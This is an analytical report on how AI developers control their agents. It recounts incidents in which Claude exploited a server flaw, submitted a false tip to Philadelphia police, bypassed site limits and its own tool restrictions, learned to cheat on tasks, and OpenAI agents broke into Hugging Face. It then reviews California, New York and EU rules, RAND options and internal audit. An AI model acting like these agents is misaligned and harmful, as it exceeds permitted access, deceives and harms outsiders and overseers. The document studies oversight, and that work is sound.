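Anthropic then extended its review to tests that were meant to use the internet, and to its staff's use of Claude. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), published on 9 October, sorts the findings into four categories: Claude ran commands on a server by exploiting a basic flaw, submitted sensitive forms, obtained data that a website had restricted, and got around limits on one of its own tools. Some of the websites belonged to US federal, state or local government agencies.

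The report and press coverage of it describe at least eight different episodes, some of which happened several times. Search Engine Journal's *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* recounts one in which a university's analysis tool returned an error, so Claude exploited a flaw in the university's server to finish its calculations. In another, an unreleased model couldn't use the practice copy of a government form and submitted the real one. One episode occurred during ordinary internal use, when a company researcher's agent took data from a state agency without paying the usual fee.

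The number of episodes is weak evidence of how often Claude behaves this way, because Anthropic repeats its test tasks hundreds or thousands of times, according to ITmedia's *「警察に虚偽情報を送信」 Claudeが“軽微な違反”をやりたい放題*. Anthropic does this partly to find rare faults. A fault with a 1 in 1,000 chance of appearing in a single run has a 63% chance of appearing at least once in 1,000 runs. When the test uses real websites, some of these faults will therefore affect real people.

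### The false tip in Philadelphia

On the night of 18 July, the model Claude Haiku 4.5 was making up example tasks on randomly chosen web pages and carrying them out. One page, on a site where the Philadelphia police collect tips, was about an unsolved murder. Claude filled in the form, stating that it recalled seeing someone who matched the description near the street named on the page, although the page didn't describe a suspect.

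The site marked the tip as spam, and it never reached investigators. Anthropic found the tip on 28 September, 72 days later, and stopped the testing process, according to CBS News' *Philadelphia police says its unsolved murder website received "false homicide tip"*. The police say the company told them on 7 October, nine days later. ITmedia gives the date as 8 October and says Anthropic completed its technical checks before notifying them.

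The police called the delay in detecting and reporting the tip "unacceptable". *Anthropic’s Claude AI submits a false tip on a Philadelphia unsolved homicide* (Anderson, 2026) quotes a police statement pointing out that unsolved cases involve real victims and grieving families. The delay is striking because people at Anthropic usually review the most suspicious sessions on its main internal platform within a week. But the company searched security tests first, where it had most reason to expect serious harm, and understandably reached a routine web test later.

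The obvious missing control was a ban on submitting forms. The Pulse of NH's *Anthropic AI model made false tip in unsolved Philly murder* quotes Anthropic's explanation that Claude's instructions prohibited logging in, creating accounts, buying things and submitting anything destructive, but not submitting forms in general. Adding such a ban would have taken almost no effort, but it might not have worked. In another test, the same model submitted forms after Anthropic had told it to stop before the final step, apparently because it expected another confirmation page. Software that blocked submissions would have been more reliable, but it would have taken some engineering time and spoiled some tests.

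Anthropic has cut off live internet access for all its internal evaluations until it can show that its safeguards and monitoring work. It has dropped some public tests or moved them offline. According to Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic restricts Claude AI internet access after bypassing safeguards*, Anthropic's new blocking tools stopped every reported case when the company tried them. Stopping those cases is a minimum requirement, since Anthropic already knew what they looked like. Tests on new kinds of misbehaviour would better show how well the tools will work.

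### Realistic tests and fast work

OpenAI and Anthropic had a good reason to leave some safeguards off. A developer learns little about whether a model can carry out a cyberattack if another system blocks every attempt. It could then underestimate the model's abilities and release it with too few protections. OpenAI says its normal safeguards would have flagged the ExploitGym tasks as unsafe, so it couldn't have measured the models' full abilities with them on.

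Realism justifies leaving out a safeguard only if the safeguard would have changed what the test measured, so it doesn't explain why OpenAI left its AI monitors off. A monitor that alerts staff, and intervenes only when an agent leaves the test environment, doesn't make the tasks easier or harder. Neither does checking whether a sandbox is connected to the internet.

Agents struggling with the 198 unsolved tasks caused most of the trouble, and 93% of the tasks they discussed with one another came from this group. However, removing these tasks could have discarded some of the most useful ones for measuring the next model, because a task that no model has solved may be very hard rather than impossible. It would be better to let agents stop and report that a task seems impossible, which OpenAI is now training them to do.

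The conflict is sharper for Anthropic's web tests. Claude's customers use it on live websites, which change constantly and sometimes fail in ways that a saved copy doesn't reproduce, so a developer that tests only on copies may miss faults that its customers then discover. Cutting off internet access for every internal evaluation is probably too strict as a permanent rule, but sensible as a temporary one for a company that doesn't yet know whether its monitoring works.

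Speed is a less defensible reason for under-investing in controls, but it seems to have mattered at OpenAI, where tests restarted two days after staff found that agents had taken over an internal service. In its July statement, OpenAI said its new controls came "at the cost of research velocity", and in August it mentioned significant costs and delays. Anthropic also paused some training, and teams it had reassigned to security had to meet set criteria before returning to their old jobs, according to Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026).

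Developers sometimes accept a delay before an embarrassing incident forces them to. In February 2026 Anthropic discarded three days of training after noticing signs that Claude was learning to cheat on its tasks. In April it froze changes to its training tasks for about a month and found problems in more than 10% of the tasks. But these faults threatened the quality of Anthropic's own model, so it had a commercial reason to fix them.

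### Whose systems the controls protected

Outsiders bore part of the harm in all these cases, and nearly all of it in the Philadelphia case. This fits the theory that firms spend too little on control because they don't pay for other people's losses. Anthropic's setup for the security tests fits particularly well. The company says the tests ran on separate infrastructure with no access to its sensitive internal systems or customer data. So when the sandbox failed, a second barrier still protected Anthropic but not other organisations.

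That may not have been deliberate, because Anthropic believed the test environment was offline, which would have protected outsiders too. But a company that valued outsiders' safety as much as its own would have had more reason to check that the environment was offline.

OpenAI's case fits the theory less well. Its agents gained administrator control of one of its research clusters on 19 July, so its own systems were also badly exposed. It probably lost more from the delays than Hugging Face lost from the intrusion, although neither company has published a figure. Like Knight Capital, OpenAI had enough at stake to justify better controls without counting harm to anyone else. A simpler explanation is that it underestimated what its models could do, and that the people who noticed the warning signs didn't tell the people who could have stopped the tests.

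The known harm was small in every case, and Anthropic describes the impact of the cases in its October report as "minimal". But whether developers under-invest depends on expected harm, and a few minor incidents are weak evidence about the risk of rare disasters. If one intrusion in 100 did $1 billion of damage and the rest did almost none, the expected harm would be $10 million per intrusion, yet there would be a 95% chance that the five known intrusions, one by OpenAI's agents and four by Anthropic's, were all minor.

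The developers were also lucky partly because other people's controls worked. Hugging Face stopped the intrusion itself, and a spam filter in Philadelphia caught the tip. If developers count on such defences, they leave everyone else to do some of the work of controlling their agents.

### Why the companies told anyone

Strict liability can discourage a firm from looking for and reporting wrongs that it would have to pay for. Yet OpenAI and Anthropic both searched widely and published findings that could be used against them. The intrusion at Hugging Face led to inquiries, and a nonprofit, Legal Advocates for Safe Science & Technology, sued OpenAI over it. OpenAI says the lawsuit is "completely without merit".

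OpenAI's first disclosure is weak evidence against the theory, because OpenAI had little to gain from hiding an incident that would probably have been traced to it anyway. Hugging Face had already published its account and, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*, reported the intrusion to law enforcement. Hugging Face's investigators had also found the network name of one of OpenAI's internal services.

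Reputational pressure then led OpenAI to disclose more. Fortune (2026) reported that AI executives were demanding further details and that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, had avoided journalists' questions. A few days later, Forlini (2026), in *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets*, compared OpenAI's short update with Hugging Face's 23-page report. The most damaging facts, such as the warning in May and the decision not to stop the test in June, appeared in OpenAI's full report on 26 August. Outsiders could hardly have discovered those facts alone, although METR and another research group, Redwood Research, published their own investigation the same day.

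Anthropic's disclosure of the Philadelphia tip is harder to explain by fear of discovery. The police didn't know about the tip until the company told them, and they would probably never have traced it. A new legal duty wasn't the reason either. The AI Kill Switch Act, a bill introduced in Congress two days after OpenAI's announcement, would require large developers to report certain serious incidents, but *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face* notes that it exempts events during structured testing.

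Anthropic may have disclosed the tip because it believes in openness or wants a reputation for it. It also had selfish reasons. It was preparing to sell shares to the public, it had already promised METR access to some of its records, and many employees must have known about the review. A failed cover-up would have hurt the company far more than an embarrassing report about a tip that did no lasting damage. Disclosure does carry the harms described by the theory of liability, but a closely watched company can suffer more if it is caught hiding something.

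OpenAI's disclosure also prompted Anthropic to search its records and find intrusions up to seven months old, a benefit for which OpenAI wasn't paid. If developers consider only their own gain from publishing such reports, they will publish too few.

As with thefts by employees, nobody knows how many cases stay hidden. Mint's *Anthropic's AI agents go rogue* cites an expert who suspects that leading AI companies have had other incidents that they either haven't detected or haven't disclosed. It is easy to believe that some went undetected, because Anthropic took seven months to find the January intrusion and missed it in its first deliberate search.

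## Legal duties and proposals for standards and internal audit

OpenAI and Anthropic largely decided for themselves how much to disclose about their agents. Laws in California and New York, and a code of practice in the European Union, now require some of that disclosure. Such rules can improve developers' internal controls by letting outsiders see them, by penalizing neglect, or by rewarding developers that find and report harm. So far, the two state laws mainly let outsiders see a little more of those controls.

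### Duties in California, New York and the EU

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) has applied since 1 January 2026, and New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Pozza, Scott and White (2026), in *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, report that Governor Kathy Hochul signed the final version of the RAISE Act in March. According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026), Hochul thought the original bill was not specific enough, and the rewritten one closely follows California's law.

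The heaviest duties in both states fall on developers with annual revenue above $500 million that have trained a model using more than 10^26 calculations. Because the computing threshold doesn't measure a model's ability, the rules might not cover a dangerous model that a developer trained with fewer calculations.

SB 53, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), requires each of these developers to publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks, meaning incidents that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or do more than $1 billion of damage. The plan must describe how the developer protects unreleased model weights from people inside and outside the company. It must also cover the risks of internal use, including the risk that a model evades the company's oversight. The developer must regularly send the state a confidential summary of its assessments of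 internal-use risk.

The EU's Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models sets out how developers can comply with the EU's AI Act. Delaney and colleagues quote its Appendix 4.4, which requires signatories to protect against insider threats, including models that steal their own weights or carry out sabotage. As written, this requirement goes further than Anthropic's security standard, which doesn't cover threats from employees with access to systems that process the weights. But the AI Act doesn't specify whether it covers internal use, so a developer could dispute how far these duties apply to a model it never releases.

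| | California's SB 53 | New York's RAISE Act | EU Code of Practice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Status in December 2026 | In force | In force from 1 January 2027 | Binds developers that have signed it; others must show in another way that they comply with the AI Act |
| Reporting on internal use | Summary every three months, or on another reasonable schedule that the developer sets | The same, but the state must agree to a different schedule | Description of security measures and of how the developer uses the model to build, oversee or test others |
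| Deadline for reporting incidents | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | 72 hours, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | 2 to 15 days, depending on severity |
| Maximum fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | Under the AI Act, 3% of worldwide revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher |

### Incidents that nobody has to report

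Under both state laws, a developer must report a theft of model weights only if it results in death, injury or a catastrophe. If an engineer sold the weights to a foreign government, the developer wouldn't have to tell either state until the theft had led to one of these outcomes.

None of the incidents at OpenAI and Anthropic clearly meets the definition. Nobody was injured when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, when Anthropic's bioweapon filters were off for its contractors, or when Claude sent the Philadelphia police a false tip. A developer must also report a model that deceives it to get round its controls, but only if the deception happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. Lawyers could argue about whether the Hugging Face intrusion qualifies. Jefferson Public Radio's *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety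 plans* (2026) reports that advocates of regulation want the threshold lowered to cover such incidents.

California's SB 53 gives a developer 15 days to report an incident after discovering it. Mondaq's *How GCs Can Get Ahead Of California's Transparency In Frontier Artificial Intelligence* notes that the law doesn't define "discover". New York's 72-hour deadline runs from when the developer knows enough to reasonably believe that an incident has happened, so it can't gain time by putting off a decision. But a developer that seldom searches its logs will discover little, and it breaks neither law unless its own plan promised a search. Anthropic took 72 days to find the Philadelphia tip, and a shorter reporting deadline would not have led it to find the tip sooner.

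### Protection for employees who report

SB 53's whistleblower protections do more to reward detection. A developer may not punish a covered employee for reporting a substantial danger of catastrophe, or a breach of the law, to the state attorney general, federal authorities, a manager, or a colleague with the authority to investigate. If an employee shows that a report contributed to a dismissal, the developer must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed the employee anyway. Covered employees can bring their own lawsuits, but only the attorney general can enforce the rest of the law, according to National Law Review's *California Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act Establishes New Compliance Frameworks* (2026).

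Large developers must also let covered employees report anonymously within the company. They must update the person who made the report every month on the investigation, and share the reports every quarter with officers and directors, except those accused in them. A rule like this might have helped at Barings, where the auditors' warning about Nick Leeson went no further than his managers.

The protection has large gaps. It covers only employees whose job includes assessing or managing the risk of critical incidents, so any other engineer who notices a fault has to rely on California's more general whistleblower law. It does not cover contractors, although about 50,000 people had access to the Anthropic platforms with missing filters. The law also does not protect disclosures to an outside evaluator, so it might not have helped the safety researchers whom OpenAI dismissed, if they were dismissed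 for what they told METR. The RAISE Act, as printed by the New York State Senate (2026), has no whistleblower section.

### Plans without a minimum

A developer can comply with the state laws and still have weak controls. Delaney and colleagues point out that both laws require a developer to describe how it manages risk and to do what it describes, but neither sets a minimum standard for those practices. For example, the laws allow a plan that lets 1,000 people copy the weights, just as they allow one that lets only 20 do so.

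A developer can also lower its standard later, as long as it publishes the new plan and a justification within 30 days of any significant change. Anthropic's exclusion of sophisticated insiders in May 2025 came before SB 53, but the law would have allowed it and required only that Anthropic publish the change and its reasons, which it did anyway.

Punishing developers for breaking promises without requiring strong ones may encourage vague promises. A promise of "appropriate monitoring" is much harder to break than a promise to review every flagged session within a week.

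The fines are too small to do much about this. Anthropic's revenue averaged about $90 million a day in the first half of 2026, so a $1 million fine is about 16 minutes of revenue. Suppose a developer promised a control that cost it $20 million a year in lost time, then quietly stopped using it. If the attorney general had a 10% chance of finding out, the expected fine would be $100,000. The AI Act's fine of 3% of annual revenue would be nearly $1 billion at Anthropic's recent rate, enough to justify the control even at the same 10% chance.

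It is also unclear how the attorney general would learn of violations. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) objects that enforcement will depend on media reports, tips from whistleblowers and the attorney general's own suspicions. An earlier California bill, SB 1047, would have required outside safety audits and made developers' liability clearer, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in 2024, and its author left the audits out of SB 53.

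### What a useful report would contain

Because the state laws leave the content of internal-use reports largely to developers, Delaney and colleagues propose a common standard. Under it, a developer would argue that its internal use is acceptably safe and support the argument with evidence on whether employees and models have the means, motive and opportunity to do harm. The table lists some of this evidence.

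| | Employees and contractors | AI models |
|---|---|---|
| Means | How much more an internal model helps with weapons or cyberattacks than public models do | Results on software and AI research tests; ability to hide reasoning |
| Motive | Vetting for high-risk jobs; security violations; number of people flagged as concerns | Behaviour when tempted in staged tests; cheating on tasks; misbehaviour in real use |
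| Opportunity | Number of people at each level of access, including access to models without safety filters | Permissions; share of AI-written code that goes live without human review; share of known bad behaviour that monitoring catches |

They expect arguments about means to weaken as models improve. Arguments about opportunity are strongest when the developer regularly tries to defeat its own controls. Reports would also have to include the best arguments against their own conclusions and the reasons any evidence is missing.

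A developer would update its report within 14 days if a new model, wider access or a serious unforeseen incident undermined its earlier argument, and otherwise every three months. The quarterly update matters because internal models often change in small steps. Delaney and colleagues warn that small improvements and new tools can add up to a much riskier system without any single change that would prompt a new assessment. They cite a January 2026 paper by Joe Kwon and Stephen Casper on gaps in the regulation of internal use.

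Delaney and colleagues treat a low number of flagged employees as reassuring if vetting is thorough, but a company that vets less carefully will also flag fewer people. Asking for the number of security violations could have the same perverse effect as strict liability, since a developer that searches harder will look worse. A regulator should therefore ask what the developer found, how much it searched, and how well its monitoring detected planted cases.

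The number of people who can copy the weights is a better indicator. It is easy to determine, hard to misinterpret, and the most important missing fact about Anthropic's exclusion of sophisticated insiders. New York could probably require developers to report it without passing another law, because the RAISE Act lets the office that enforces the act add reporting requirements.

Delaney and colleagues want developers to send the part of their reports on insiders to regulators confidentially, since details of vetting and monitoring could help a thief. Confidential reports would do little for customers, who still couldn't tell good security from bad. The regulators' copies could also be stolen, although both states must limit which officials can see them. Confidential reports are therefore most useful if the regulator can act on them, but under SB 53 California can't order a developer to strengthen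 a weak plan.

### Why financial controls don't cover model weights

Companies listed on American stock exchanges already have strict duties on internal control, but these concern their accounts. Under the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, which Congress passed in 2002 after accounting scandals at Enron and other companies, chief executives and finance chiefs must certify financial reports, and managers must assess every year whether the controls over financial reporting work. At larger companies, an outside auditor must also test those controls.

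The act is meant to make accounts reliable, so it covers controls against the theft or misuse of assets only if their failure could materially affect the financial statements. A thief who copies model weights leaves the originals in place, and accounting rules generally treat research spending as an expense rather than an asset. A company's accounts could therefore be accurate even if every engineer could copy the weights. Google's parent company was subject to the act the whole time Linwei Ding was uploading files.

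If AI agents write the software that bills customers, auditors will want to know who approved the changes and whether an agent could alter the records. A company that builds good access controls for these audits might extend them to research, but the act doesn't require it to.

Anthropic would come under the act if it went ahead with its planned share sale, though a newly listed company can usually leave the managers' assessment out of its first annual report. The warnings about insiders and AI agents in its October 2026 prospectus describe how investors could lose money. They don't commit Anthropic to any particular control, and they may protect it from investors who later complain they weren't told.

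Congress could create a similar duty for model security, requiring managers to assess the controls over weights and agents every year and an outside auditor to test them. The auditor's tests would matter more than an executive's certification, since Knight Capital's chief executive had certified the trading controls that failed.

### Lessons from other industries

Several American industries have had to make firms pay for security that they wouldn't otherwise have bought. For RAND, Mitch, Malone and colleagues (2025), in *Governance Approaches to Securing Frontier AI*, compared seven sets of rules, including those for nuclear plants, chemical sites, the electricity grid, health records and payment cards. They found that firms complied less, and left more gaps in their security, when a regime was weak in any of four elements:

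- **Leadership and capacity.** The body in charge needs legal authority, expertise and enough staff. The team that enforces health privacy rules shrank by 30% between 2010 and 2023, to only 60 investigators at one point, while complaints and data breaches increased.
- **Security requirements.** Detailed rules are easy to check but can lead firms to tick boxes. Flexible rules suit varied workplaces, but firms may spend too little unless somebody reviews their plans.
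- **Verification.** The Defense Department used to let contractors vouch for their own security. When auditors checked a sample in 2019, they found failures as basic as missing multifactor authentication, and the department now requires independent assessments for many contracts.
- **Enforcement.** Standards for the electricity grid were voluntary for years, and some companies didn't fully follow them. In 2005 Congress gave the industry's standards body the power to penalise violations.

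SB 53 is weak on at least three of the four. Developers write their own requirements, no independent body has to verify that they follow them, and the fines are small. New York has done more about capacity by putting enforcement in the department that supervises its banks and insurers and charging developers for the cost.

AI should be easier to supervise than health care in one respect, because there are far fewer organisations to inspect. The health privacy rules cover more than a million organisations, so 60 investigators would have about 17,000 each. If a regulator had 60 inspectors for six large AI developers, each developer would get ten. It would be harder to hire inspectors who understand the systems well enough and don't prefer to work for the companies they inspect.

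### RAND's four options for AI

Mitch and colleagues set out four ways to improve security at AI developers and give their own ratings of each:

| Option | Security achieved | Likely compliance | Burden on developers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standards that the government enforces | High | High | High |
| Approval for sales to the federal government | Medium | Medium | Medium |
| Certification by an industry body | Medium to low | Medium to low | Low |
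| Self-regulation with government help | Low | Low | Lowest |

Under the strictest option, a new institute in the Commerce Department would review developers' security plans, inspect their offices and try to break into their systems. It could fine a developer, publish its failures or suspend its operations. This would let the government see developers' controls and would make neglect expensive. The option would also reward detection if the institute set much lower fines for problems that developers found and reported themselves, as in the composite regime.

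If standards were a condition of approval for federal use, developers that wanted government contracts would have a strong reason to comply. But a developer could avoid the standards by giving up those sales, so the government couldn't make them too demanding.

An industry body would audit developers and list those that passed in a public register, so customers could at least see whether a developer met a common standard. The payment card industry created such a system because one careless shop or bank could cause fraud that hurt the rest. AI developers have less reason to police one another, since much of the harm from a stolen or sabotaged model would fall on the public. Mitch and colleagues find that governments have led where a security failure could be catastrophic for outsiders, as with nuclear plants and dangerous chemicals.

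Under self-regulation, developers would choose their own controls, and the government would share intelligence and offer to help test systems and vet staff. That help could be valuable, because a company can't discover on its own that a job applicant works for a foreign intelligence service. But it wouldn't get a developer to adopt controls that it knows it needs but doesn't want to pay for.

These ratings are judgments. Mitch and colleagues found too little public data to tell which existing regimes produce the best security, and they interviewed relatively few current employees of AI developers. The order still seems right for compliance, since evidence from health care and defence shows that a firm's own assurances can be very unreliable.

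### California's next steps

The federal government and California are moving in opposite directions on AI regulation. In late September 2026, AI executives met President Trump and endorsed a policy that favours self-regulation, according to Mondaq's *California Finalizes Next Wave Of State AI And Privacy Regulation*. Trump had issued an executive order against state AI laws in December 2025, and a federal law could override SB 53.

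Governor Newsom signed two California laws on AI auditors in September. Mondaq's *California Establishes First-in-the-Nation Framework For Verifying Independent AI Auditors* explains that they don't require developers to get audits, but an audit can help reduce a developer's liability if its AI does harm. This liability provision rewards developers for having their controls checked, which SB 53 does not. Its value will depend on whether courts give credit for any audit or only for a thorough one.

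The new rules bar auditors from evaluating their own earlier work, and anyone who was responsible for a developer's controls must wait 12 months before auditing them. But auditors would still depend on developers for business. CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases* quotes Rif Saurous of METR, who told a state senate hearing that auditors are "under soft pressure" to stay on good terms with AI companies.

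In November a group of experts advised California to fix several weaknesses in SB 53. Random Lengths News' *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards* (2026) reports that under their proposals the state would set baseline standards for every large developer and require independent testing during training, development and release. This would close the gap that Delaney and colleagues identified. Developers would have to report serious incidents within 48 hours, contractors and former employees would gain whistleblower protection, and the state might assign auditors so that developers couldn't choose lenient ones.

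Auditors would also have to give regulators their full findings, according to UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models*. The state could order a model to be shut down immediately if there was compelling evidence of an imminent catastrophe. None of this is binding until the legislature acts, which can't take up new bills until 7 December.

### Auditors who report to the board

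A developer can have its controls tested before any law requires it. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (Gomez, Buick and colleagues, 2025) proposes that AI companies adopt internal audit, which is already standard at banks and listed companies. Internal auditors test a firm's controls and report directly to its board, so the managers who run the controls can't keep the results from the board. A chief audit executive would propose which risks to examine, and the board would approve the plan.

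Gomez and colleagues distinguish audits of the models, of the systems around them and of the company's governance. Model audits test, for example, whether safety filters work, but can't prevent theft of the weights. System audits matter most for insider risk, because they cover access to unreleased models, the security of the weights, logging and the response to alerts. An auditor might check whether someone without approval can reach the weights, or stage a suspicious session and see whether anyone stops it.

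Governance audits examine who makes decisions and whether the board gets the right information. They are the cheapest kind of audit, but they can be falsely reassuring if nobody tests the systems too. Gomez and colleagues cite Equifax, a credit-reporting company that suffered a huge data breach in 2017. It had risk registers and written procedures but had failed to fix a known flaw in its software.

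Internal audit might have prevented some of the earlier failures. At Knight, auditors who started from the ways the company could lose money might have noticed the missing limit on its trading. At OpenAI, an audit of how staff passed on security warnings might have revealed that leaders weren't hearing about agents that had reached the internet.

Finding the problem wasn't enough at Barings, so directors would also have to insist on changes and have someone check that managers had made them.

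### Slow audits and secret systems

Annual audits, the usual practice for high-risk areas, may be too slow for AI developers. If a control fails at a random time and auditors test it once a year, the failure lasts six months on average before they find it. With quarterly tests, the average falls to about six weeks. Anthropic's bioweapon filters were off for nearly a year. Quarterly tests would probably have caught the lapse much earlier, provided the auditors had thought to test the contractors' platforms.

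More frequent audits take more staff time, and Gomez and colleagues doubt that full quarterly audits would be sustainable across a whole company. They suggest automatic, continuous checks for systems such as logging and access controls, and extra audits after serious incidents. Automatic checks can also fail, so they need auditing too.

Secrecy makes internal controls hard to audit. Auditors who can read only policies and procedures can't tell whether staff follow them. To test the controls, they need interviews, incident records, logs and sometimes access to the models, but this makes the auditors a potential insider risk too. Gomez and colleagues recommend limiting that risk with monitored sessions, secure rooms and access that expires. If a company still refuses access, they want auditors to state plainly that they can give only limited assurance.

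Employees can do internal audits without sending secrets outside the company, but outsiders may not trust the results. An outside firm looks more independent, but the developer has to share more sensitive information with it, and the firm may want to sell the developer other services. Gomez and colleagues prefer a permanent head of audit inside the company who brings in outside specialists when needed. That seems sensible, provided only the board can dismiss the head of audit and set their pay.

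Internal audit makes controls visible to directors but not to the public. It also gives someone in the company a professional reason to look for weaknesses, which the state laws mostly do not. But a board that fears lawsuits may prefer a narrow audit. The EU Code makes it harder for the board to avoid the subject altogether. According to Gomez and colleagues, signatories must assign responsibility for assessing whether their risk management works and report the results to the board.

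### Cost and small developers

Industry groups opposed even SB 53 as too expensive. The Los Angeles Times' *Newsom signs AI transparency bill prioritizing safety* (2025) quotes the Chamber of Progress, a trade association, complaining that developers would have to spend significant time and resources on "hypothetical risks". This objection has weakened since AI agents broke into real companies' systems, but writing reports still leaves security staff less time for security work.

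The direct cost of internal audit is modest for a large developer. A team of 20 auditors at $300,000 each would cost $6 million a year. If a theft of weights would do $500 million of damage, the team would pay for itself by reducing the annual chance of theft by 1.2 percentage points. A developer that bore only $100 million of that loss would need a reduction of 6 percentage points to justify the same team, so voluntary audit teams are likely to be too small.

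The cost is much more serious for small firms. The same $6 million is about 0.02% of Anthropic's recent annualized revenue, but 12% for a start-up with $50 million in annual revenue. Mitch and colleagues warn that strict standards could keep new companies out of the market, citing small health care providers that struggled to complete the risk assessments their regulator required. SB 53 avoids most of this problem by applying its main duties only to companies with more than $500 million in revenue.

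However, a stolen model is just as dangerous if its developer is small. Rules based on what a firm's models can do would protect the public better than rules based on its revenue, though they would put the heaviest burden on some firms that can least afford it. Small developers could reduce the cost by sharing outside auditors. Gomez and colleagues cite Monzo, a British bank that outsourced all its internal audit in 2018, when it was young, and had brought most of the work in-house by 2024.
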